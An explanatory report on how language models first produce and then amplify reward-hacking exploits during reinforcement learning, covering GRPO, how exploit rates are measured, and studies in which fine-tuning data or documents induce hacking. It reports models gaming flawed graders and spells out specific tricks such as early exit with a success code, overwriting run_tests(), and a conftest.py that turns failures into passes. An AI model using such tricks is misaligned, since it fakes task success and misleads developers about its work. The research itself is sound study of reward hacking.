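# How language models first find exploits during reinforcement learning

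## How reinforcement learning samples and rewards a model's answers

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it late in a language model's training. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing (pretraining). Developers often then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. The effect can be large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a pretrained model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

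Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to earn the reward without doing the task. Researchers call such a behaviour an exploit, and they call the use of exploits reward hacking. Training strengthens only answers that the model has written, so explaining how a model learns an exploit requires explaining how it came to write the first one.

### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, which Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* as a map from a prompt to a probability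 distribution over responses. The starting policy is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from the policy, including any reasoning and tool use.

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published set of models, introduced the name. Previously, a second neural network trained on human preferences scored the model's answers. RLVR replaces this network with a check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. When no simple rule can check an answer, developers often use another language model as a judge, and researchers now commonly count that as RLVR too.

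In a programming task, a training step might start with the software drawing a batch of prompts, one of which asks for a function that sorts a list of dates from oldest to newest. The policy then produces several independent rollouts for each prompt, which together form a group. DeepSeek drew 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts for each, for a total of 512 rollouts. It sampled at temperature 1, which means that the software used the model's probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.

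Next, a grader scores every rollout. For competition programming, DeepSeek ran the submitted code against a fixed set of test cases and added a smaller check that the model had put its reasoning inside the required tags. In the simplest arrangement, the score depends only on the test results, and a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

The software then uses these scores to update the model. Many of the experiments on exploits use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the average reward of its group. A rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below that average, scaled by how much the rewards in the group vary.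 If 4 of the 16 date-sorting programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program is 0.75 above it and each failing one is 0.25 below. *COPO* (2025), which introduced a later variant of GRPO, describes the update as making rollouts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 16 programs pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

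The adjusted model becomes the policy for the next step. Many developers also include a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million rollouts.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If a program earns its reward because one line tampers with the tests, its ten lines of sensible code receive the same advantage as that line. Over many rollouts, the policy learns whatever the rewarded ones have in common.

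### The reward that training uses and the one the developer means

Suppose the grader in the date-sorting task appends the tests to the submitted program, runs it, and counts the run as a pass if it finishes without an error. One of the sixteen rollouts is a program with a single instruction, to quit immediately and report success. The tests never run, but the grader records a pass and the rollout earns a reward of 1. If most of the honest attempts fail, this rollout scores above its group's average, and the update makes programs like it more likely.

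The proxy reward is the score that training uses, and the true reward is the score that a perfect check of the intended task would give. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as reward hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. It introduces a small environment in which both rewards are easy to compute. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle (combine these numbers to reach that target) as two files, one holding the puzzle and the other holding the test. It can supply a correct expression, but it can also change the target to something easier or rewrite the test so that it always reports success. Training uses the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward. The experimenters compute the true reward separately and never feed it back to the model. In ordinary training, measuring the true reward separately is often impractical or impossible,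 which is why so much of the evidence on exploits comes from toy environments.

Studies differ in what they count as a hack. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used coding problems whose prompt mentions a function, run_tests(), without showing it, so that a model can write its own version. They count a rollout as a hack if the model's own tests pass but its code fails the real ones. They also count a rollout with correct code if the model's tests would have passed a trivial placeholder. Khalifa and colleagues' definition would not count that second kind of rollout as a hack, so hacking rates from different studies don't measure quite the same thing.

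The mismatch between proxy and true reward is nearly unavoidable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A pair of reward functions is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the first reward but lower on the second. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although it achieves half as much. They proved that, over the set of all possible policies, any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. They deliberately assumed nothing about how training moves through these policies, so the theorem cannot be used to predict whether a particular run will find a particular exploit.

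### Where the exploration comes from

Reward hacking is older than language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the standard example, a boat-racing game in which the program controlling the boat earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The program circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

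In games like this one, classical methods can discover something new simply by acting at random some of the time. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) describes the most basic version, from the game-playing algorithm DQN. With a small fixed probability, the system ignores its current best guess and picks any of the available actions. Other algorithms add random noise to a steering angle or a motor force. A boat has only a few controls, and random steering can easily carry it into a cluster of items, which gives the system a reward to learn from.

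Random action of this sort would be useless in a language model, where each token is an action. Llama 3, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Picking among them blindly would yield gibberish, and a particular line of code twenty tokens long would turn up about once in 10^102 attempts. Developers therefore do not add blind actions. Exploration comes mainly from sampling randomly from the model's own distribution, which concentrates on text that resembles what the model has learned to write. A short instruction to quit a program is far more likely to appear this way than through blind picking, because such instructions are ordinary code. An equally short trick unlike anything in the model's training may have practically no chance of appearing.

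Foster and colleagues call this passive exploration, because the standard algorithms have no explicit mechanism for promoting novelty. The number of responses that must be scored depends on what they call coverage, which is roughly how many responses one would have to draw from the starting model before a highly rewarded one appeared by chance. They cite a proof that, in the worst case, a simple passive method needs about that many scored responses, up to a ceiling that depends on the KL penalty. Their examples are new mathematical proofs and programs, but the argument uses only a response's reward and probability, so it seems to apply equally well to a response that earns its reward dishonestly.

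Some researchers add a bonus for unusual answers, or branch the search at points where the model is uncertain. According to the survey, most such methods vary individual tokens but do little to change the overall strategy, so many answers that look different follow the same plan. The model's distribution over answers also shifts during training. An answer that was very unlikely at the first step may be more likely by the five-hundredth, because updates on other answers have moved the model toward it.

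### From a flaw to a habit

People often say that a model "found a loophole". The phrase runs together four facts:

- The environment contains a flaw.
- The policy produces a rollout that exploits the flaw.
- The grader rewards that rollout.
- Training makes the exploit common.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. This report covers the period from the first sampled exploit to the point where exploits are common. It doesn't cover how flaws get into training environments, but it is safe to assume that some are there. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

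A model can go through a whole training run without exploiting a flaw in its environment. The research group EleutherAI built exploitable coding environments and tried many versions of reinforcement learning on them, varying the hyperparameters and the mixture of exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, six of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning never learned to use the flaw and got better at the puzzles instead. Neither result on its own shows whether the models never wrote an exploit or wrote a few that had no lasting effect.

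Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, separate these possibilities more clearly. They used GRPO to train a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. One of their judges accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of problems. Yet when a policy with no planted exploits trained against that judge, only 5 of its 76,800 rollouts contained any of the 14 kinds of empty answer they were watching for, and none of the 14 became common.

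They also produced the opposite case, in which the policy kept producing exploits but the grader almost never rewarded them. They planted empty answers in the fine-tuning data so that the starting policies wrote such answers fairly often, then trained these policies against a stricter judge called xVerify. xVerify accepted each of the standard empty answers on at most 0.4% of problems, and no exploit spread in any of these runs.

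Even a rewarded exploit may take a long time to spread. Discovery is the first time a rollout containing the exploit is both sampled and rewarded, and onset is the training step at which the exploit becomes common. In the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the exploits that became common had each collected between 234 and 804 rewarded rollouts before onset. In a preliminary check, they rigged a judge to accept any answer that lacked the required box around the final result. Onset came at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, or two per step on average. At close to that rate, discovery would have come within the first few steps, more than a hundred steps before a change in the hacking rate would have been noticeable.

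The timing of onset also depends on how researchers define "common". Lyu and colleagues tested the policy every ten steps and set onset at the first of two consecutive tests in which an exploit's share of the answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points since the start. Deng and colleagues set it at the first step where at least half of all rollouts were hacks. A run that levels off with hacks in a third of its answers therefore reaches onset only under the first definition.

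## How often an untrained model already produces an exploit

Researchers can look for an exploit in an untrained model, meaning one that has not yet started reinforcement learning, by sampling many rollouts and counting those that contain the exploit. The starting rate of an exploit on a single prompt is the probability that one rollout triggers a given detector. The starting rate over a training set is the average of these probabilities across its prompts. This definition leaves several choices open, and they can change the rate more than tenfold.

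### What the rate counts

Suppose that ten programming prompts each mention a test function called run_tests(), and that a researcher draws 1,000 rollouts per prompt. In 20 of the 10,000 rollouts, the model writes its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, distinguish three outcomes in cases like this. Say that the 20 rollouts divide as follows:

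- 8 contain code that fails the real tests but passes the model's own. These are successful hacks.
- 5 contain code that fails even the model's own tests. These are failed attempts.
- 7 contain correct code, which would have passed anyway.

The rate is 0.08% if only successful hacks count and 0.2% if every overwrite counts. The most useful count for predicting the effect of training may be the 15 overwriting rollouts that earn the reward, or 0.15%. Seven of them solve the problem, but training reinforces the whole rollout, so it can strengthen the overwriting in those seven too.

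The starting rate also depends on the denominator. When Khalifa and colleagues tested models on ordinary programming problems, they divided the number of hacks by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests. They argue that a solution that fails those tests provides no evidence about reward hacking, and that a model too weak to pass any test would otherwise look honest. If 2,000 of the 10,000 rollouts in the example earn the reward, this method turns 0.08% into 0.4%. Before Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 3% of its passing solutions on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, were hacks. Their method is sensible for comparing models, but a starting rate should be calculated over all rollouts, because discovery depends on how many exploits turn up among all of them.

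The average rate can also differ greatly from the rate on individual prompts. If 15 of the 20 overwrites came from one prompt, the rate on that prompt is 1.5%, while most of the others may have produced none. Deng and colleagues measured the rate separately for each of their 992 test-overwriting problems, using 1,024 rollouts per problem, or about a million in total.

The measured rate of exploits depends on what the detector counts as one. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and rewarded any program that passed them. Many programs passed the examples but failed the full tests because they were wrong. Programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer at first but eventually dominated training. The detector therefore counts a program as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the other tests. A looser detector would have given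 a higher starting rate, made up largely of ordinary mistakes.

False alarms are a particular problem when the exploit is rare. If a detector flags one honest rollout in 1,000 and the exploit occurs once in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flagged rollouts are honest.

The starting rate also depends on the wording of the prompt, so a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. A model is more likely to write a function called run_tests() if it has just read that name. In the example-test environment, the instructions include a request for minimalist code and end with a request to make it as easy as possible, which is close to requesting a hard-coded answer.

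### Measured values

The table gives three published starting rates, including one from EleutherAI's later work on early signs of reward hacking.

| Model and setting | Measured rate | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, early version of the programming environment of Wong and colleagues | 0.09% | A successful or attempted overwrite of the tests |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, mathematics problems of Lyu and colleagues | 19 of 174,760 (0.011%) | An answer that fits any of 14 judge-fooling patterns, whether or not a judge accepts it |
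| GPT-OSS-20b, first checkpoint of EleutherAI | 2 of about 10,000 (0.02%) | A successful exploit, after a prompt that hints at the flaw |

All three rates are below one in a thousand, but they aren't comparable enough to rank the models. The Qwen3-4B figure covers a single exploit and includes failures. The Qwen2.5 figure is the total for 14 patterns, so the average pattern appeared about once in 130,000 responses. GPT-OSS-20b had help from its prompts and had already been fine-tuned for one step on other exploits.

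The smaller counts are also imprecise. If the rollouts are independent, 2 hits in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.002% to 0.07%. For 19 hits in 174,760, the range is narrower, from about 0.007% to 0.017%.

Some exploits are more common before training. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat environment in which the model earns half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-4B sometimes did this before any training, which is unsurprising because chatbots commonly agree with users. Since the model didn't need to discover this exploit, the researchers measured changes in the hacking rate instead of counting the runs in which hacking appeared.

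### When the sample contains no exploit

An exploit that never appears in a sample may still have a rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent rollouts all miss the exploit is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one hit more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n for n above about 30, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

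Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse to plan sample sizes. Showing that an exploit's rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 rollouts in which the exploit never appears.

Lyu and colleagues measured each starting policy on each set of problems with 4,000 rollouts. If an exploit appears in none of them, its rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. But one of their training runs contains 76,800 rollouts, which at a rate of 0.075% would include about 58 exploits even if training never made them more likely.

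If a sample of n rollouts contains no exploits, a run of N rollouts could still contain up to about 3N/n. Lowering that limit to one exploit requires a sample three times as large as the run. For DeepSeek's run of about 5.3 million rollouts, this would mean sampling some 16 million before training. If a sample of 10,000 contained no exploits, the run could still contain up to about 1,600. Sampling before training is therefore rarely a practical way to show that a run will never encounter an exploit.

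A small sample can still show which exploits are common enough to spread within 300 steps, which is what Lyu and colleagues wanted to know. In their main runs, every exploit that spread started at a rate of at least about 30 in 4,000, so a sample of 4,000 would very probably have caught each of them.

The limit is also much weaker for individual prompts than for the average. If a million rollouts spread over 992 prompts produced no exploits, the average rate would be below about 3 in a million, but the rate for any one prompt, with its 1,024 rollouts, could still be as high as 0.29%.

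The rule also holds only if the detector would have recognised the exploit. Finding no matches for 14 known patterns puts no limit on how often the model produces an exploit that fits none of them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero.

The same arithmetic bounds the false-alarm rate of Lyu and colleagues' detectors at 0.024%, since they flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. That bound is about twice the rate of judge-fooling answers in their base model, so the check on reference solutions can't by itself rule out that the 19 hits there were false alarms. False alarms probably don't explain them, though, because the detectors ignore any response with a filled-in final answer or real mathematical work.

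### Estimating a rate without waiting for the exploit

When a model's true exploit rate is far below 1/n, n ordinary samples will almost always contain no exploits. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that ordinary sampling then cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. Importance sampling is an alternative that draws from a different distribution, where the rare event is more common, and then corrects for the change.

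Suppose a model writes a certain opening sentence once in a million rollouts, and an exploit follows that sentence half the time. Ordinary sampling would take about two million rollouts to find one exploit. A researcher could instead start every attempt with that sentence, find that about half produce exploits, and multiply that fraction by one in a million. A few dozen attempts would give a reasonable estimate of the exploit rate, one in two million.

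The estimate covers only exploits that begin with the supplied sentence. If the model also produces the exploit once in 10,000 rollouts from some ordinary opening, the estimate will be about 200 times too low, and more attempts with the same sentence will not reveal the error.

Wu and Hilton tested the approach on transformers of one to four layers, looking for inputs that make the model output one particular token. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. They warn that importance sampling will probably fail when examples of the behaviour are hard to find. An exploit is a much harder target than a single token because a model can write it in many ways.

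### EleutherAI's test on programming exploits

EleutherAI used the djinn library to generate 1,200 programming problems covering 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem comes with a flawed grader and a secure one, and an exploit is a program that passes the flawed grader but fails the secure one. One flawed grader skips every test if a certain phrase appears anywhere in the program, even in a comment. Another accepts the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a correct result. EleutherAI kept only problems that DeepSeek Chat V3 failed to solve, and added a hint to each prompt that gave enough information to exploit the flaw.

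EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 14 kinds of exploit, saved checkpoints during training, and tested them on ten other kinds. It left two of the ten out of its main analyses because they often result from plain bad code. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it allowed many more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve and avoided persistent software problems.

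For importance sampling, EleutherAI placed the beginning of a piece of reasoning in the subject model's output and let the model continue from there. For one problem, the estimated probability of an exploit is:

estimate = (1/m) × Σ E(xᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here m is the number of attempts, yᵢ is the reasoning prefix in attempt i, and xᵢ is what the subject model writes after it. E(xᵢ) is 1 if xᵢ is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. p(yᵢ) is the probability that the subject model would have written the prefix unaided, and q(yᵢ) is the prefix's probability under the model that supplied it. Averaging the estimates over a set of problems gives the rate for that set.

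Good prefixes must lead to exploits and be text the subject model might plausibly write. EleutherAI produced them with a method called reasoning interpolation. It fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on the ten test exploits, using examples that went straight from question to exploit without reasoning. It then let the donor reason before answering. The donor still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally stated the intention to exploit the grader. EleutherAI expected the reasoning to remain natural to the subject model because the fine-tuning had not trained the reasoning directly.

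The donor's prefixes worked better than two alternatives. At the first checkpoint, its five-word prefixes had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the subject model, or about 1 in 7 million, and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Prefixes from a donor in another model family, Qwen 3, led to exploits almost as often (3.8%) but were far less probable, at −44.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to write exploit-oriented reasoning, produced prefixes that scored −28.8 and led to exploits 0.5% of the time.

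To check the estimates from reasoning interpolation, EleutherAI also ran the subject model without prefixes, with 64 attempts per problem at the earlier checkpoints and 3 at the later ones. The table compares the estimates with the rates measured in these runs.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
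| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At checkpoints 1 to 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They were also unstable, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. EleutherAI explains that each early estimate typically rested on one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. A few large weights can also push the average above 1, which is how the formula produced impossible values above 100%. By the time the estimates were roughly right, exploits were common enough to count directly.

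Four of the more complicated kinds of exploit did not appear in the direct samples until checkpoint 25. The importance-sampling estimates looked better for these, at 0.081% against a measured 0.099% at that checkpoint. Earlier estimates had no measured rate to be compared with. The direct samples included about 4,000 attempts on 62 problems at each early checkpoint, and by the rule of three, finding none of these exploits in that many attempts is consistent with any rate up to about 0.075%. The importance-sampling estimate at checkpoint 1 was about 2 in a trillion.

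### Predicting which exploits would take hold

EleutherAI also tested whether the trend in the estimates was informative even though their level was wrong. For each kind of exploit, it fitted a line to the first few estimates and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would exceed 10% before training ended. The rate passed 10% in six of the 16 cases and stayed below it in two others where the model was trained on exploits. The remaining eight cases came from control training on unrelated data, which never taught the model to exploit.

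EleutherAI scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Reasoning interpolation scored 0.90 with checkpoints up to about the sixth and 1.00 with checkpoints up to about the fourteenth. At the later cutoff, prefixes from the Qwen donor scored 0.82 and Claude's prefixes scored 0.52. Predictions based on the probability that the subject model assigned to some example exploits scored 0.45.

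The perfect score is weak evidence that the method would work in practice. As EleutherAI acknowledges, the task mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from one trained on something else. A developer would need to predict which exploits will emerge within a single reinforcement learning run, and only the two negative cases from the exploit-trained model resemble that problem. The donor had also trained on the kinds of exploit that EleutherAI wanted to predict, whereas a real run might find one that nobody had listed. EleutherAI also describes the training data inconsistently, stating in the main description that the subject model trained on separate exploits but listing the test problems as its training set in the technical settings. If the settings are right, the subject had already seen the exploits in question.

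### Accidental exploits come first

The choice of prefixes may have caused some of the error in the early estimates. EleutherAI used only donor reasoning that had ended in an exploit, which strictly requires an adjustment to q. On a subset of problems, it found that this adjustment would change the weights by about a quarter at most, far too little to explain a 100,000-fold error.

The more likely explanation is that the prefixes prompted a different kind of reasoning from the kind that led the subject model to exploits unaided. The prefixes made the model start by reasoning about how to exploit the grader. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning in its unaided exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", and found none in most of the early exploits.

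| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no exploit-related words | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

The early exploits looked accidental, with harmless reasoning that happened to end in code the flawed grader accepted. Later ones increasingly looked deliberate. Four exploits are too few to support a percentage, but the fall from 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15 to 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44 is hard to attribute to chance. A word search is a crude test of intention because a model can plan an exploit without using any of the listed words.

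Some of these exploits could happen by accident. One of the two exploits at the first checkpoint used the grader that skips all tests when it finds a certain phrase. A model that copied the phrase from the hint into a comment would trigger the skip without planning to cheat.

This also helps explain how the slope could be informative when the level was so wrong. The prefixes measured the probability of deliberate exploitation, which was negligible at first and grew as fine-tuning continued, but not the accidental exploits that made up most of the early total.

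The study fine-tuned the model on exploits, so it does not establish that reinforcement learning would produce the same shift from accidental to deliberate exploits. But a grader that checks only the program gives both kinds the same reward, so a starting rate has to include both. Counting both requires examining the program itself. At checkpoint 15, searching the reasoning for exploit-related words would have missed 35 of the 56 exploits.

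## Where the starting rate comes from

A model's starting rate for an exploit depends on all of its earlier training and on the wording of the prompts. Much of what it knows about exploits comes from pretraining. Public code and documentation explain how to end a program early, redefine a function or change how a test framework reports its results, and any of these can defeat a carelessly written grader. But a model that can explain such a trick may almost never use it on a programming problem.

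### Knowledge and inclination

Knowledge and inclination are both probabilities under the same policy, but for different prompts. Knowledge is the probability that the model recognises or describes the exploit when someone asks about exploits. Inclination is the probability that it uses the exploit when the prompt only sets a task. The starting rate measures inclination on the training prompts.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested knowledge of three ways to fool pytest, a common tool for running Python tests:

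- ending the process with a success code before any test can fail
- returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with
- adding a configuration file, conftest.py, that makes pytest report failures as passes

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B identified these tricks as hacks when asked six two-option questions, such as whether ending the process early is a safeguard or a reward hack. This is an easy test, since each question describes the exploit and guessing is right half the time. It is harder to bring up an exploit when answering a general question, and harder still to use one in the middle of a task.

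The starting rate also depends on skill. When EleutherAI told models to look for exploits in its programming problems, the Llama family found far fewer than Qwen 3 did. A model that is poor at finding exploits can have a low starting rate of successful ones even if it is strongly inclined to try.

### A few hacks among the fine-tuning examples

The clearest evidence that earlier training can create an inclination to cheat comes from the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, where a model can either solve a puzzle or tamper with the puzzle or its test. The test checks that the expression uses every number exactly once, contains only arithmetic and reaches the target. The true reward applies these checks to the original puzzle, so it stays exact even if the model changes the files. Because every answer has to reprint both the puzzle file and the test file, the model can cheat without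 any extra step by writing a different number in place of the target.

The eight models were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without being fine-tuned first. In one published answer, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tries three combinations, which give 29, 163 and 175, and suggests the puzzle may contain an error. It then calls 175 the closest it can get, although 29 was closer, and writes 175 into the file as the target. The reasoning contains no plan to fool the test. The answer shows how easily a failed honest attempt can turn into an exploit, but it comes from a trained model, so it doesn't show what the first exploit looked like.

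In the second experiment, the models first learned from worked solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini failed to find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the test to always return True. Those answers also passed, so they stayed in the data and made up about 1.2% of it, or roughly 187 examples.

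After five passes through this data, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. Reinforcement learning then amplified the behaviour, in some models within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack when trained directly, had hacking rates that peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most probable next token.

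A control run establishes that the 187 hacks were responsible, which this comparison alone can't do because fine-tuning changes a model in many ways. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

The control also shows that a training curve gives little information about the starting rate, because the curve appeared to start at zero whether or not the model's fine-tuning data included the hacks.

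Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked in fewer than 20% of their answers. To test whether the smaller models had seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of exactly 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The table gives the approximate hacking rate each model reached in reinforcement learning.

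| Model | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking took off later when hacks made up 5% of the examples than when they made up a larger share. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks is what matters. But at a fixed dataset size, the number of hacks rises with their share, so this test can't separate the two. A comparison with the main experiment suggests that the share matters more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in fewer than 20% of its answers after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but in about 80% after training on 100 to 400 hacks among 2,000. The comparison is rough, because the larger dataset also gave the model much more practice at solving the puzzles honestly.

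Fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions may itself reduce hacking, either by making the model better at the puzzles or by making it less likely to change the target. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of its answers when it went through reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning, compared with the 19% in the table.

The fine-tuning data also seems to determine which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on o4-mini's answers, rewrote the test in practically all of its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in all of its hacks and never changed the test. The two models also differ in size, which could explain some of the difference, but the match between teacher and student is hard to dismiss. Lyu and colleagues relied on the same effect when they planted particular empty answers in their fine-tuning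 data.

When one model learns from another, it is standard practice to keep only the answers that pass the test. This filter is a concern for developers because it discards honest failures and keeps successful hacks. On harder problems, where honest attempts fail more often, it would make hacks a larger share of the data.

### Documents that describe exploits

A demonstration shows the model both that an exploit exists and that an answer may contain it. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open models to reproduce an earlier Anthropic experiment. Their training material came closer to teaching only that the exploits exist. They generated about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described the same three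 pytest exploits. They then trained four models on these documents: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion.

The trained models learned about the exploits from the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of their answers, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on vulnerable programming problems with no description of the exploits in the prompt, the trained models hacked at a rate that Golechha and colleagues describe as extremely small, and the original models never did.

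For reinforcement learning, though, the difference between never using an exploit and using it extremely rarely may be what matters. Golechha and colleagues next gave the models a short course of instruction tuning, then trained them on programming problems where all three exploits could work. The prompts didn't mention the exploits. The researchers did two runs with each model. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, while the GPT-OSS models didn't learn to in any of theirs.

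Even with the Olmo models, Golechha and colleagues had to enlarge the groups of rollouts and loosen a limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, which suggests that the exploits were still rare at the start. The experiment also doesn't show how much the documents contributed, because the researchers disabled the exploits in the comparison runs. An Olmo model without the documents might have found the exploits anyway.

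Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University used a similar design with four other models: Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four learned to hack within 500 steps of GRPO. The documents presented reward hacking as misaligned behaviour, but the models still learned the exploits described in them. The models settled on different exploits. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the process early, while the larger Qwen model mostly added a conftest.py file. The smaller Qwen model also ended the process early, but it started doing so later in training and did it less often. The documents seem to have given the models a range of possible exploits, and each model's other training seems to have influenced which ones it used.

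Documents can affect a model's inclination to hack more directly if they describe what the model itself does. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic wrote one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often games its reward and another about one that never does. Neither set included examples of hacking. Training on the first set raised their largest model's hacking rate on mostly office-style tasks from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%.

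They also gave a smaller Claude model simple Python problems along with the grading code, which had a flaw and comments pointing it out. After a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the model tried to overwrite the test in 0.02% of cases without any documents, 0.09% with the first set of documents and 0.01% with the second. Later, more realistic training brought the rate back to about zero.

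The documents can still have an effect when the rate is near zero. In a further experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues took models that almost never reasoned about reward after later training, then trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had been trained on documents about a reward-gaming Claude ended up reasoning about reward much more often.

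### Training a model not to hack

If the inclination to exploit is partly learned, developers should be able to reduce it before reinforcement learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20b to follow a constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. They trained it first on synthetic documents, then on example answers, and then through reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded compliance.

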